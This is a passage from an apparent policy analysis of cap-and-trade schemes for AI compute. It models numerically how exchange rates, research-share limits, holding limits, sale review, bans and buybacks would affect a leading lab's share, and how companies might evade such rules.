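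**Spreading access.** Smaller users have less compute after selling allowances, but they receive money in return, about 10.5 in the example. Whether this is a loss depends on what they want access to. A hospital that wants to use a good model may be better off if the leader runs it efficiently and sells the service at a reasonable price. A university that wants to train its own models, or study how they fail, needs compute. If it sells its allowances, it can buy answers from the leader's model but may be unable to inspect the model's internals.

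## Rules that would limit the flow to frontier labs

A government could keep allowances tradable but change the terms on which frontier labs buy them. It could require more allowances from the labs for each unit of compute, restrict what they use the compute for, limit how much each may hold, or buy up allowances and cancel them. These rules differ in how far they restrain the leader and how much they reduce the gains from trade. In the leader example with a cap of 50 units, free trade moves 9.1 units to the leader, which then uses 34.1. This produces a private gain of 10.0 over a split of 25 units each with no trade.

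### Charging the leader more allowances per unit

Joel Christoph's article for the World Economic Forum, which defends tradable permits, also proposes that developers surrender permits at different rates. A regulator would cap the compute available for high-stakes training runs. Developers with stronger safeguards and a lower risk of misuse, as judged by independent evaluators, would surrender fewer permits for each unit of compute. Christoph compares this with the rules that require banks to hold more capital against riskier assets.

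The number of allowances a user surrenders per unit is its exchange rate. Suppose the leader has to surrender two and everyone else one. If an allowance costs a, the leader's full price is 1 + 2a and the others' is 1 + a. The allowances they use have to add up to 50:

2 × 50 × (1 + 2a)^(−0.5) + 50 × (1 + a)^(−1.5) = 50.

This gives a price of about 2.35. The leader's use falls from 34.1 units to 20.9, but the others' use falls proportionally more, from 15.9 to 8.1, so the leader's share rises slightly, from 68 to 72 per cent.

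The leader's share hardly changes because the rule raises everyone's costs. The leader now needs twice as many allowances for the same work, and its bids double the allowance price. The leader's full price rises by 166 per cent and the others' by 56 per cent. But the others' demand is three times as elastic, so they cut their use by 49 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for the leader. If their elasticities were equal, the leader's share would fall.

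Total compute also drops, from 50 units to 29.1. To keep it at 50, the government would have to issue more allowances:

| Leader's exchange rate | Allowances issued | Total compute | Leader's use | Others' use | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 34.1 | 15.9 | 68% |
| 2 | 50 | 29.1 | 20.9 | 8.1 | 72% |
| 2 | 80.3 | 50 | 30.3 | 19.7 | 61% |
| 5.1 | 152.7 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
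| 0.5 | 50 | 72.4 | 44.8 | 27.6 | 62% |

With 80.3 allowances, an exchange rate of 2 reduces the private gain only slightly, from 10.0 to 8.4, because it blocks just the least valuable trades. This rate is right if a unit of compute does about 0.86 more harm in the leader's hands than in anyone else's. An exchange rate of about 5.1 would eliminate trade completely.

The last row of the table shows a risk in Christoph's version, which sets the rate by safeguards rather than size. If evaluators approved of the leader's safeguards and let it surrender half an allowance per unit of compute, the leader would use more compute than under free trade, and total compute would rise well above 50. A regulator would have to adjust the number of allowances whenever the safeguard ratings changed.

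A discount for safety would still correct one fault of an ordinary market, the disadvantage it creates for cautious labs. If a lab uses a quarter of its compute for safety work and the allowance price is 1.15, giving it an exchange rate of about 0.53 would leave it with as much compute for everything else as an otherwise identical lab that does no safety work.

Labs would press evaluators hard because so much money would depend on the ratings. In the version with 50 allowances, lowering the leader's rate from 2 to 1.9 would save it about 4.9 allowances a year, worth 20 billion dollars at the prices used in the treaty example. Christoph also expects developers to split large training runs into pieces that fall below the threshold, and would rely on random audits and rising penalties to deter this.

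### Separate allowances for different uses

A government could issue different classes of allowance and forbid trade between them, as Alaska's fishery council did for boats of different lengths. If frontier labs received one class of 25 units and all other users received another, the leading lab could not buy from those other users, and the 10.0 of private gain would disappear. Frontier labs could still trade with one another, so the rule would limit them as a group but would not stop one lab from buying all the others' allowances.

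Bornstein and Bedi divide compute by use instead. They would cap only inference, because they fear that a cap on all AI development would damage leading research. Company i would receive

A_i = O_i × B × C_i

allowances. O_i is the number of operations it performs, B is a benchmark for the power each operation should need, and C_i is an adjustment that is normally 1. A regulator could lower C_i to penalise a company, for instance for monopolistic behaviour. A company that needs E_i of power per operation can then perform A_i / E_i operations without buying anything.

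Suppose B is 0.9. An efficient small company performs 10 operations and needs 0.8 allowances for each, so it receives 9, uses 8 and sells 1. A leader performs 100 operations and needs 1 allowance for each, so it receives 90 and has to buy 10. For the leader, another operation uses one allowance now and earns 0.9 later, a net loss of 0.1 if the delay does not matter. Lowering the leader's C_i to 0.8 would raise that loss to 0.28, so a small change in the adjustment can have a large effect.

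The formula does not fix the total number of allowances. If every company doubled its operations, each would receive twice as many allowances unless the regulator lowered the benchmark.

Bornstein and Bedi's model also indicates that small companies would gain income but lose access to compute. They prove that every company in the model performs fewer operations with the cap than without. Suppose an operation costs 0.01, an allowance to perform it costs another 0.01, and k, which sets how quickly errors fall with compute, is 1. Without a cap, a company performs 10 operations. If it receives free allowances for 10, it performs about 7.1 and sells the remaining allowances. The company is better off overall, but it uses 29 per cent less compute and the loss from its model's errors is 41 per cent higher.

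Allowances that holders can use but not sell would improve access more. Suppose universities would use 2 of the 50 units in the leader example under free trade, and the government gives them 5 that they cannot sell. They would use all 5, because even the last is worth more to them than the ordinary cost of running it. The leader's use would fall from 34.1 units to 32.7. The universities might prefer the money from selling their allowances, so the rule makes sense only if society gains from their research.

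A cap on inference alone could also speed up frontier research. Suppose a lab splits 50 units of compute evenly between research and serving customers, and the cap forces it to halve its inference. Since the cap does not cover training, the lab could move the 12.5 spare units there and do 50% more research. A cap on training alone would encourage the opposite shift, because a lab can run existing models to produce training data and classify that work as inference.

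Classes are harder to evade when they depend on the hardware. Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, includes such an option for consumer chips, which someone could otherwise collect in large numbers to train AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, if production of consumer hardware were heading for about twice its current level, governments could apply cap-and-trade to ordinary consumer chips and put no limit on chips redesigned so they can't train AI.

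### Free trade beside other limits

Plan A puts almost no restrictions on trading permits. It appeared in July 2026 in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Under the plan, governments cap the production of compute and robots, auction permits and let companies trade them freely.

The cap is loose compared with the leader example. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, quotes a limit of fourfold growth a year, which would allow the United States 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032. A lab that only kept its share could then quadruple its compute every year, roughly as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025. The reviewer expects the robot cap to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. An equal limit per person would reduce China's lead over the United States in robots, while the United States would object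 to a limit based on the number of robots each country already had.

Plan A restrains frontier labs in other ways. Countries stop AI development for a time in the mid-2030s, when AI matches top human experts, and companies have to publish their AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, said in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that a monopoly or oligopoly on AI would be terrible. He expects other companies and countries to catch up even without a direct limit on market share, because the leaders would be moving slowly and could no longer keep their methods secret.

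Publication would also lower the leader's bids for compute. Suppose the leader would otherwise divide its compute evenly between research and customers, with an elasticity of 0.5 for each, and publication lets it keep only half the value of additional research. Under a cap of 50 units, it would buy 30.9 units instead of 34.1, and its research would fall from 17.1 units to 12.8. The permit market would work as before. Competitors could use the published results, so the other half of the research's value would not be lost, but the leader would no longer count it when deciding how much compute to buy.

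A company could evade this rule by keeping its best methods to itself, so inspectors would need to see what runs on its research clusters. The limit on capability has a different weakness. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises Plan A for having no real procedure for deciding which training practices to prohibit. In the scenario, countries ban a practice when a majority of them, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe. The countries that host frontier labs would probably have the most bargaining power, so the limit might be weakest where the permit market had sent the most compute.

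Another objection, from Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, is that Plan A would leave a small group owning the machines. The plan would reduce income inequality by paying the permit revenue to citizens as a dividend, which they treat as equivalent to a tax on compute and robots that funds a basic income. They see one practical advantage over a tax, since companies would find it harder to avoid paying if they have to buy a permit before they build anything.

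One proposal is to give everyone a share of the capital itself and bar people from selling or accumulating these shares, because otherwise the scheme would stop reducing inequality. This rule addresses who receives the income from compute. But the effect of a cap meant to slow the frontier depends more on who uses the compute, and citizens who owned data centres could still rent them to a frontier lab.

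### Limits on the share used for research

In late 2026, several researchers turned their attention from how much compute labs have to how they use it. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what pacing the frontier would mean in practice. Fist and colleagues propose waiting until automated AI research crosses a danger threshold, then giving companies incentives to move resources away from the riskiest work.

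*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a more definite rule, under which each company would keep capabilities research below a fixed share of its compute. The company would log and classify its computing jobs and regularly publish the share of compute each type uses, and an outside auditor would check the result. Larsen and Dean estimate that a limit of 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period when AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. They call this a rough estimate and think a year would probably not be enough to prevent a disaster. In his interview, Kokotajlo suggested a similar split of 80 per cent for customers and 20 per cent for research and development.

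Larsen and Dean count any work that makes models more capable as capabilities research, including safety research with that side effect. In their example, capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 per cent of a company's compute, and the share used to serve customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent.

Because the limit is a share, buying more compute raises the permitted amount. At 15 per cent, every 100 additional units allow 15 more for capabilities research. If the company in the example quadrupled its compute in a year, 19 per cent of the new total would be a larger amount than 64 per cent of the old total. Regulators would have to keep lowering the share or add a ceiling in absolute units.

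Under a tradable cap, the limit could even draw compute towards the leader. Suppose research may take at most a share s of its compute. When the limit binds, each unit the leader buys adds s units of research and 1 − s units for customers. It therefore keeps buying until

s × R′(r) + (1 − s) × C′(c) = p,

where R′ and C′ are the marginal values in research and customer use. Take the leader that would otherwise divide its compute evenly and set s at 0.15. Under a cap of 50 units, its research falls from 17.1 units to 6.1, but its total use rises from 34.1 to 40.4. The others are left with 9.6.

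The leader uses 34.3 units to serve customers. The last unit is worth only 0.53, about half the ordinary cost of running it. The leader accepts the loss because more customer work entitles it to more research.

An absolute ceiling avoids this. If regulators limited the leader to 6.1 units of research however much compute it had, it would need only 25.7 units of compute in total, leaving 24.3 for the others. Research would fall by the same amount, but the private cost would be about a third lower.

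Limiting capabilities research to a share of each company's compute also favours companies that use many chips for other work. Google holds about a quarter of the world's AI compute, so 15 per cent of that would be almost 4 per cent of the world's total. OpenAI probably used between 11 and 15 per cent of the world's working compute at the end of 2025, which would allow it about 2 per cent. Google could therefore do about twice as much capabilities research as OpenAI if it could count its cloud business and other services in its total. Smaller labs would have a reason to merge with companies that run large recommender systems.

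The limit also depends on companies classifying their work honestly. In a longer version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) would have companies publish their figures every two weeks, for example, with descriptions of randomly chosen projects that they had not counted as capabilities research. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic method would not withstand strong pressure to cheat, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all the company's compute, a lab that reported 15 per cent might be using 21 per cent. A ceiling on the size of a single training run would be easier to state, but would not limit how many smaller runs and experiments a lab could do.

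### Holding limits

A limit on the share of compute allowances that one owner may hold or use would be much like the limits in fisheries, except that it would need to be lower. OpenAI has more compute than most labs but would be far below the 35 per cent limit for surf clams. Even a limit of 15 per cent per lab would let five labs hold 75 per cent, so restraining the labs as a group would require a joint limit or a separate class.

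Suppose the leader in the example may use at most 30 of the 50 units. The private gain falls only from 10.0 to 8.1, because the limit blocks the last 4.1 units of trade, which create the least value. A limit of 25 units would eliminate the gain.

The sellers lose from the limit at 30. Because the leader may buy only five units, the others compete to sell them, and the allowance price falls from 1.15 to about 0.84. The others' share of the gains drops from 2.9 to 0.7, while the leader's rises slightly, from 7.1 to 7.5, because it pays less for the units it buys. A leader might therefore support a moderate holding limit, especially if the limit would also stop rivals from growing.

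Unlike a fixed exchange rate, the limit holds when demand grows. If the leader's demand doubled, the limit would keep the leader at 30 units, compared with 45.3 under free trade.

A lab can get around the limit by having a partner run its inference. Suppose the lab may use 25 units and would normally give half to research. If a cloud company uses its own allowances to run the lab's models for customers, much as Microsoft runs OpenAI's, the lab can put all 25 into research, more than the 17.1 it would use under free trade. To prevent this, the limit would have to count compute that others use to serve the lab's models, or apply to research directly.

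### Approving each sale

Regulators could instead review every sale, as the FCC does when companies resell spectrum licences. In principle, they could approve a sale to a university and reject the same sale to a frontier leader.

Officials would have trouble telling a valuable sale from a nearly worthless one. The first units sold to the leader create far more private value than the last, but all of them trade at the same price. The buyer and seller would always claim that their sale was one of the valuable ones. An official who also had to judge how much harm the buyer might do would be guessing at both the sale's value and the harm.

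The November rule on Chinese companies' use of rented chips gives an idea of the workload. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, the Bureau of Industry and Security expects about a hundred more licence applications a year. It will review each one individually and has not said what factors it will weigh. Trade in the leader example moves the equivalent of about 1.6 million H100s, which would take about 2,000 sales of 760 each, roughly the size at which the rule applies.

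If reviews cost traders 0.5 per allowance in fees, lawyers and delay, the leader would end up with 31.8 units and the private gain would fall to 6.0. A tax of 0.5 on each allowance sold would leave the leader with the same number of units, but the government would collect 3.4, bringing the total gain to 9.4. Review is worth its extra expense over a tax only if officials can identify the most harmful sales.

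Labs could avoid review by renting chips from a company that already has allowances, or by buying the company, so officials would also have to approve leases and mergers. A slow review could take up much of the life of a lease like Anthropic's with SpaceX, which either side can end with 90 days' notice.

Plan A would control the chip supply similarly but leave permits freely tradable. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the United States and China would tell manufacturers to ship chips only to licensed customers and would send inspectors to check. Officials would then need to examine large hardware deliveries, which are easier to find than changes in who holds an allowance.

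### Banning trade

A ban would keep the leader in the example at 25 units and prevent the private gain of 10.0. That loss grows as users' needs change. If the leader's demand doubled, a ban would prevent a gain of about 128.

Governments could still correct the worst mismatches by changing the allocation each year. But users would then lobby for larger quotas, and if the regulator responded to evidence of need, labs would have a reason to use as much compute as possible. A new company would have to persuade officials to take quota from someone else or keep some in reserve.

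A ban on trading allowances also fails if chips can still be rented to the highest bidder. If the cloud companies that rent chips to labs received the allowances and could serve any customer, they would rent to whoever paid most, and the leader would again end up with 34.1 units. For the ban to work, the company whose workloads run on the chips would need to hold the allowance.

### Buying allowances and retiring them

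A government that does not want to single out frontier labs could buy allowances and cancel them. Cancelling 10 of the 50 would have the same effect as holders leaving them unused. The leader's use would fall to 29.6 units, but its share would rise to 74 per cent, and more than half of the cut would fall on everyone else.

Buying and retiring allowances is also expensive. The purchases would raise the allowance price to about 1.85, so the 10 allowances would cost 18.5 a year, or about 77 billion dollars at the earlier prices. To hold the leader to 25 units, the government would have to retire 18.75, which would leave only 6.25 for the others and cost about 233 billion dollars a year.

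Issuing fewer allowances would have the same effect on use as buying them back. A government that auctioned allowances would earn more by selling fewer, since 40 at 1.85 bring in 74 and 50 at 1.15 bring in about 57. Buybacks make sense mainly when the government has already given out long-lasting allowances and wants to compensate the holders. Private donors could also retire allowances, but the government would have to promise not to replace them.

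### Evasion through affiliates, rented chips and other companies' models

Rules that treat the leader differently from other users create a gap between what an allowance is worth to the leader and what it is worth to the others. With the leader limited to 25 units, the gap is 2.4 per unit. If the ordinary cost of 1 corresponds to the October rental price of $2.77, that is about $6.70 per H100 hour. A company that secretly did the leader's work under its own allowances could split that amount with the leader. Tighter rules would increase the reward for doing this.

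The simplest way around such a limit is to split the lab into several companies. The American rental rule tries to prevent this by counting companies by their ultimate parent and by covering intermediaries that knowingly serve them. A data centre that does not answer questions about its customers comes under suspicion. But regulators can trace a parent only if they can see who owns each company. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, the policy researcher Ryan Fedasiuk notes that Brazil, one of five countries with additional restrictions under the rule, has weaker requirements to disclose who operates a business.

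Renting chips is harder to control when the rule depends on where the chips are. As written, the November rule does not apply to data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects officials to clarify this. A compute cap would have the same gap if it covered only some countries or only large data centres.

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that a company can get around almost any limit on AI research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored compute. Plan A estimates that governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips. The untraced 1.5 per cent of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI counted would be about 260,000, or 15 per cent of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. That is too little to match a frontier lab but could support many hidden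 experiments.

A lab can also buy the results of computing instead of compute itself, for example by having another company run its experiments or generate and filter its training data. Dean and Larsen list outside compute and misclassified research among the forms of cheating that worry them most, partly because both can happen without any intent to deceive. They want companies to state explicitly that they are doing neither.

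Buying ordinary access to a competitor's model is the hardest case for these rules, because millions of legitimate customers do the same. A lab can train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind American labs, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American labs through distillation and other means. Distillation mostly helps followers, because a leader has no better model to copy, although a leader can still pay others to do its routine computing.

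A regulator could count compute against the allowance of whoever ultimately benefits from it, including a share of the compute behind any model output that a lab buys for training. This would work for a few large contracts between companies, but not for every purchase of model access. The rule would also require cloud companies to reveal more about their customers, which Christoph acknowledges could turn monitoring into surveillance of private companies.

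### How the rules compare

In the table, half of the leader's compute goes to research unless a rule changes that share. The private gain is measured against a baseline of 25 units each with no trade, and it includes the ordinary cost saved when total compute falls. For published research, the baseline also includes publication. The gain excludes any harm a rule prevents, so a rule with a negative figure may still be worthwhile.

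| Rule | Leader's use | Leader's research | Leader's share | Private gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free trade | 34.1 | 17.1 | 68% | 10.0 |
| Leader surrenders two allowances per unit, 50 issued | 20.9 | 10.5 | 72% | −35.7 |
| Same, with 80.3 issued | 30.3 | 15.2 | 61% | 8.4 |
| Free trade with published research | 30.9 | 12.8 | 62% | 3.7 |
| Research at most 15% of leader's compute | 40.4 | 6.1 | 81% | −53.9 |
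| Research at most 6.1 units | 25.7 | 6.1 | 51% | −36.1 |
| Holding limit of 30 units | 30.0 | 15.0 | 60% | 8.1 |
| Review costing 0.5 per allowance | 31.8 | 15.9 | 64% | 6.0 |
| No trade, or separate classes of 25 units | 25.0 | 12.5 | 50% | 0 |
| Government retires 10 allowances | 29.6 | 14.8 | 74% | −4.6 |
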